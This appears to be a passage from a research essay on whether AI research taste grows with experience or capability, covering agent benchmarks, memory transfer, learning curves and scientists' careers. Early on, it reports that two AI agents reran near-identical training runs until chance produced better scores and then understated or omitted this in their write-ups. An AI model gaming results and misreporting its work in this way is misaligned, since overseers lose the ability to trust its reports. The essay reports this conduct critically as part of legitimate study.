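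Epoch AI gave its agents a much larger budget in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

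GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% before adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have relied on existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and understated this or left it out when they wrote up their results.

The test shows that a large budget of experiments does not guarantee good research. It can't show whether the agents learned too little from their results or started with poor ideas, because no agent worked with a smaller budget or with another agent's results. There is a hint from newer models that already knew about SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up on this good direction after several negative results, which were presumably caused by a flaw in its implementation. Experience improves taste only if the experiments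 are sound and the researcher interprets them correctly.

Forethought suggested that AI systems could write up their discoveries and train their successors on the reports. If the reports are misleading and present lucky runs as real improvements, taste gets worse even as the stock of experience grows.

Older agents also stopped benefiting from further work. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether an agent based on GPT-5 could improve on the baselines from five award-winning papers. The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method. Performance leveled off after about nine hours. The agent's limited memory for long projects was one of several causes, so the plateau is weak evidence about how much a better system can learn from experiments.

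### How much a model learns from each result

Wen and colleagues also trained the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 6,000 pairs to test whether a more capable model learns more from the same results. The older model's accuracy rose from 45.0% to 53.7%, a gain of about 9 points, compared with 25 points for GPT-4.1. Part of the difference may be due to information in the models' original training data, which ended almost three years earlier for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

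Wang and colleagues gave 13 models the same records for the small language model. With these records, the models' rank correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so some models evidently used the records better than others. Without records, they ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. The worst model with records therefore beat the best model without them, which counts against the idea that taste depends only on capability.

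Adding records of results improved Opus 5's predictions more than extra thinking did. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. This fits Sourbut's expectation that the returns to deliberation run out quickly, but the evidence covers only predictions about one small model.

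There is also some evidence that models are getting better at learning from practice. In Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. A game gives clear, quick feedback, so the improvement might not carry over to research, where one informative result can take weeks.

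Qin and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, memory improved the stronger model's final results less than the weaker model's. This is less encouraging for the combined formula, in which capability and experience multiply each other. Strong models may already know most of what they could learn from a few small projects. They also had less room to improve on the tests, so the results could differ on harder problems.

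None of these results measures q, the rate at which learning improves as software improves. Estimating q would require comparing how well models of known software efficiency learn from the same new results when they start with the same prior knowledge.

### How quickly lessons lose their value

Wang and colleagues also gave Opus 5 records from other systems. In the eight-round test, 244 records from four other small language models improved the final result by 11.6%, about three-quarters of the 15.8% improvement from the same number of records from the model under study. Across five such models, records from the other four raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, although for two of the five the improvement was within the margin of error.

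Research on coding agents has found a similar pattern. In *MUSE* (2026), an agent for scientific programming solved 44.3% of problems without memory, 62.1% with lessons from a different benchmark and 66.4% with lessons from the same one, so lessons from the different benchmark gave about 80% of the benefit. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) finds that agents mostly transfer advice on how to work, such as how to test a fix, from one kind of coding task to another, and much less knowledge of the subject. This supports Sourbut's distinction between general habits of exploration and a feel for a particular field. It also suggests that less of the benefit would carry over as the work got less similar.

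Predictions based on past experiments are sometimes worse than predictions made without them. Muon, an optimizer (a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training), had improved several of the systems in Wang and colleagues' records. A simple statistical method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would also help a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

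The same statistical method usually beat the unaided Opus 5 when the records came from the system it was predicting. When they came from other systems, its average correlation fell to 0.36, below the 0.63 that Opus 5 achieved with no records. How fast experience loses its usefulness thus depends partly on what is using it. A capable model can work out why an experiment succeeded and whether the reason still applies, so capability might keep lessons useful for longer as well as speed up learning.

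Agents don't always check whether lessons from earlier work still apply. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), researchers erased an agent's memory partway through a project. This hurt in one case, where GPT-5.5 returned to a sorting method that it had already found to be slow. In others, memory had kept the agent on a poor approach that it would have avoided with a fresh start. Qin and colleagues likewise saw Sonnet 4.6 stick with a weaker type of model because of overly specific notes from an earlier problem.

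All of these changes are small compared with those in a takeoff. Wang and colleagues' five language models have about 100 to 190 million parameters and use broadly similar methods. Wen and colleagues' system still did well on ideas newer than its training examples, but those ideas came at most about a year later, and the study does not report whether accuracy declined with time. No one has yet measured how much progress it takes to make half of today's lessons useless.

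### Learning curves

Records from whole fields cover longer periods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats the contest as a record of cumulative effort on one research problem. The Muon optimizer came out of the contest in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

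A power law often describes records of this kind well, with each doubling of the number of attempts cutting the time by a similar percentage. It might seem to follow that contestants get better at choosing what to try. But a power law can arise with no learning at all. Suppose every attempt is a random draw, and the chance that a draw beats a time t is proportional to t^k. After n attempts, the best time is then roughly proportional to:

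n^(−1/k)

If k is 2, four times as many attempts halve the record, even though the thousandth attempt is no better chosen than the first. If taste improved, a rising share of attempts would succeed, or the gain per attempt would grow after adjusting for the increasing difficulty. The share that succeed can't be calculated from the contest's list of records, because it leaves out failed attempts.

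Industrial learning curves have the same problem, and it is also hard to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared ways of forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, did best, but a simple trend over time did nearly as well. Production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and when that happens the two methods predict almost the same costs. Experience and effective compute likewise rise together across successive AI models, so comparing those models can't separate the effects of the two.

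If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict slower progress, while a time trend would predict that progress would continue at the same rate. A takeoff with a fixed supply of chips is a similar break from past growth, so a good fit to past data is little help in forecasting it.

### Scientists' careers

If taste comes from experience, scientists should choose better projects as they get older. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found no such improvement when they measured citations. A scientist's most cited paper was about equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Famous work tends to come early because scientists publish more papers then. Scientists differed widely in how much their papers were cited, and these differences stayed fairly stable throughout their careers.

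Three of the same researchers later helped qualify this result in *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Wang, Sinatra and colleagues, 2018), which found that a person's best works cluster in time. But the streak could start at any point in a career, so it doesn't look like the product of steadily growing experience either.

These findings are evidence against a high return to experience among working scientists, and they suggest that much of the variation in taste comes from lasting differences between people rather than from how many experiments they have seen. They are weaker evidence about AI systems. A first paper usually reflects a supervisor's taste as well as the student's, which would hide early learning. Older scientists may also learn a great deal but lose as much as their field changes, so their taste stays about the same. Papers report the experiments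 that worked, so citations per paper do not measure value per experiment.

### A test at increasing distance

Researchers could test directly whether experience improves taste by giving copies of the same model different amounts of experience, then setting them new problems, some close to that experience and some far from it. They could measure taste as Sherburn's TasteVal does, by the compute the model saves in matching an expert.

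The number of records should vary widely, say from 50 to 3,200. Testing several amounts could reveal both the model's initial stock of experience and the return to more experience, whereas comparing one amount with none would leave the initial stock unknown. Once the new records greatly outnumber what the model already knew, quadrupling them should double its taste if a is 0.5 and raise it by about a third if a is 0.2. A control group should receive the same number of irrelevant records, as in Qin and colleagues' experiment, because any detailed advice about research might help.

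The problems could start with new changes to the system that produced the records, then move to a system of the same size built with a different recipe, a much larger model, and finally a different kind of AI system. How quickly the benefit faded would indicate how fast experience loses value. Repeating the test with a larger model trained on the same text would show whether capability improves choices directly or mainly by helping the model learn more from each record.

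If taste comes from capability, records should make little difference, and the larger model should choose better on both nearby and distant problems. If taste comes from experience, records should help a lot on nearby problems and less on distant ones, and the larger model would have little advantage on the distant ones. If both matter, the larger model should choose better without records and may also gain more from them.

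Even the model without records would have been trained on text about related experiments. Researchers could reduce this problem by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes AI research. They could afford this only for fairly small models, which might be too weak to do research.

Wang and colleagues have already covered the two nearest distances for the selection of experiments, and their records could be a starting point. The jump to a much larger model matters more for takeoff but takes far more compute to test. Each experiment in the comparison would take about a hundred times the compute if the model had ten times as many parameters and was trained on ten times as much text.
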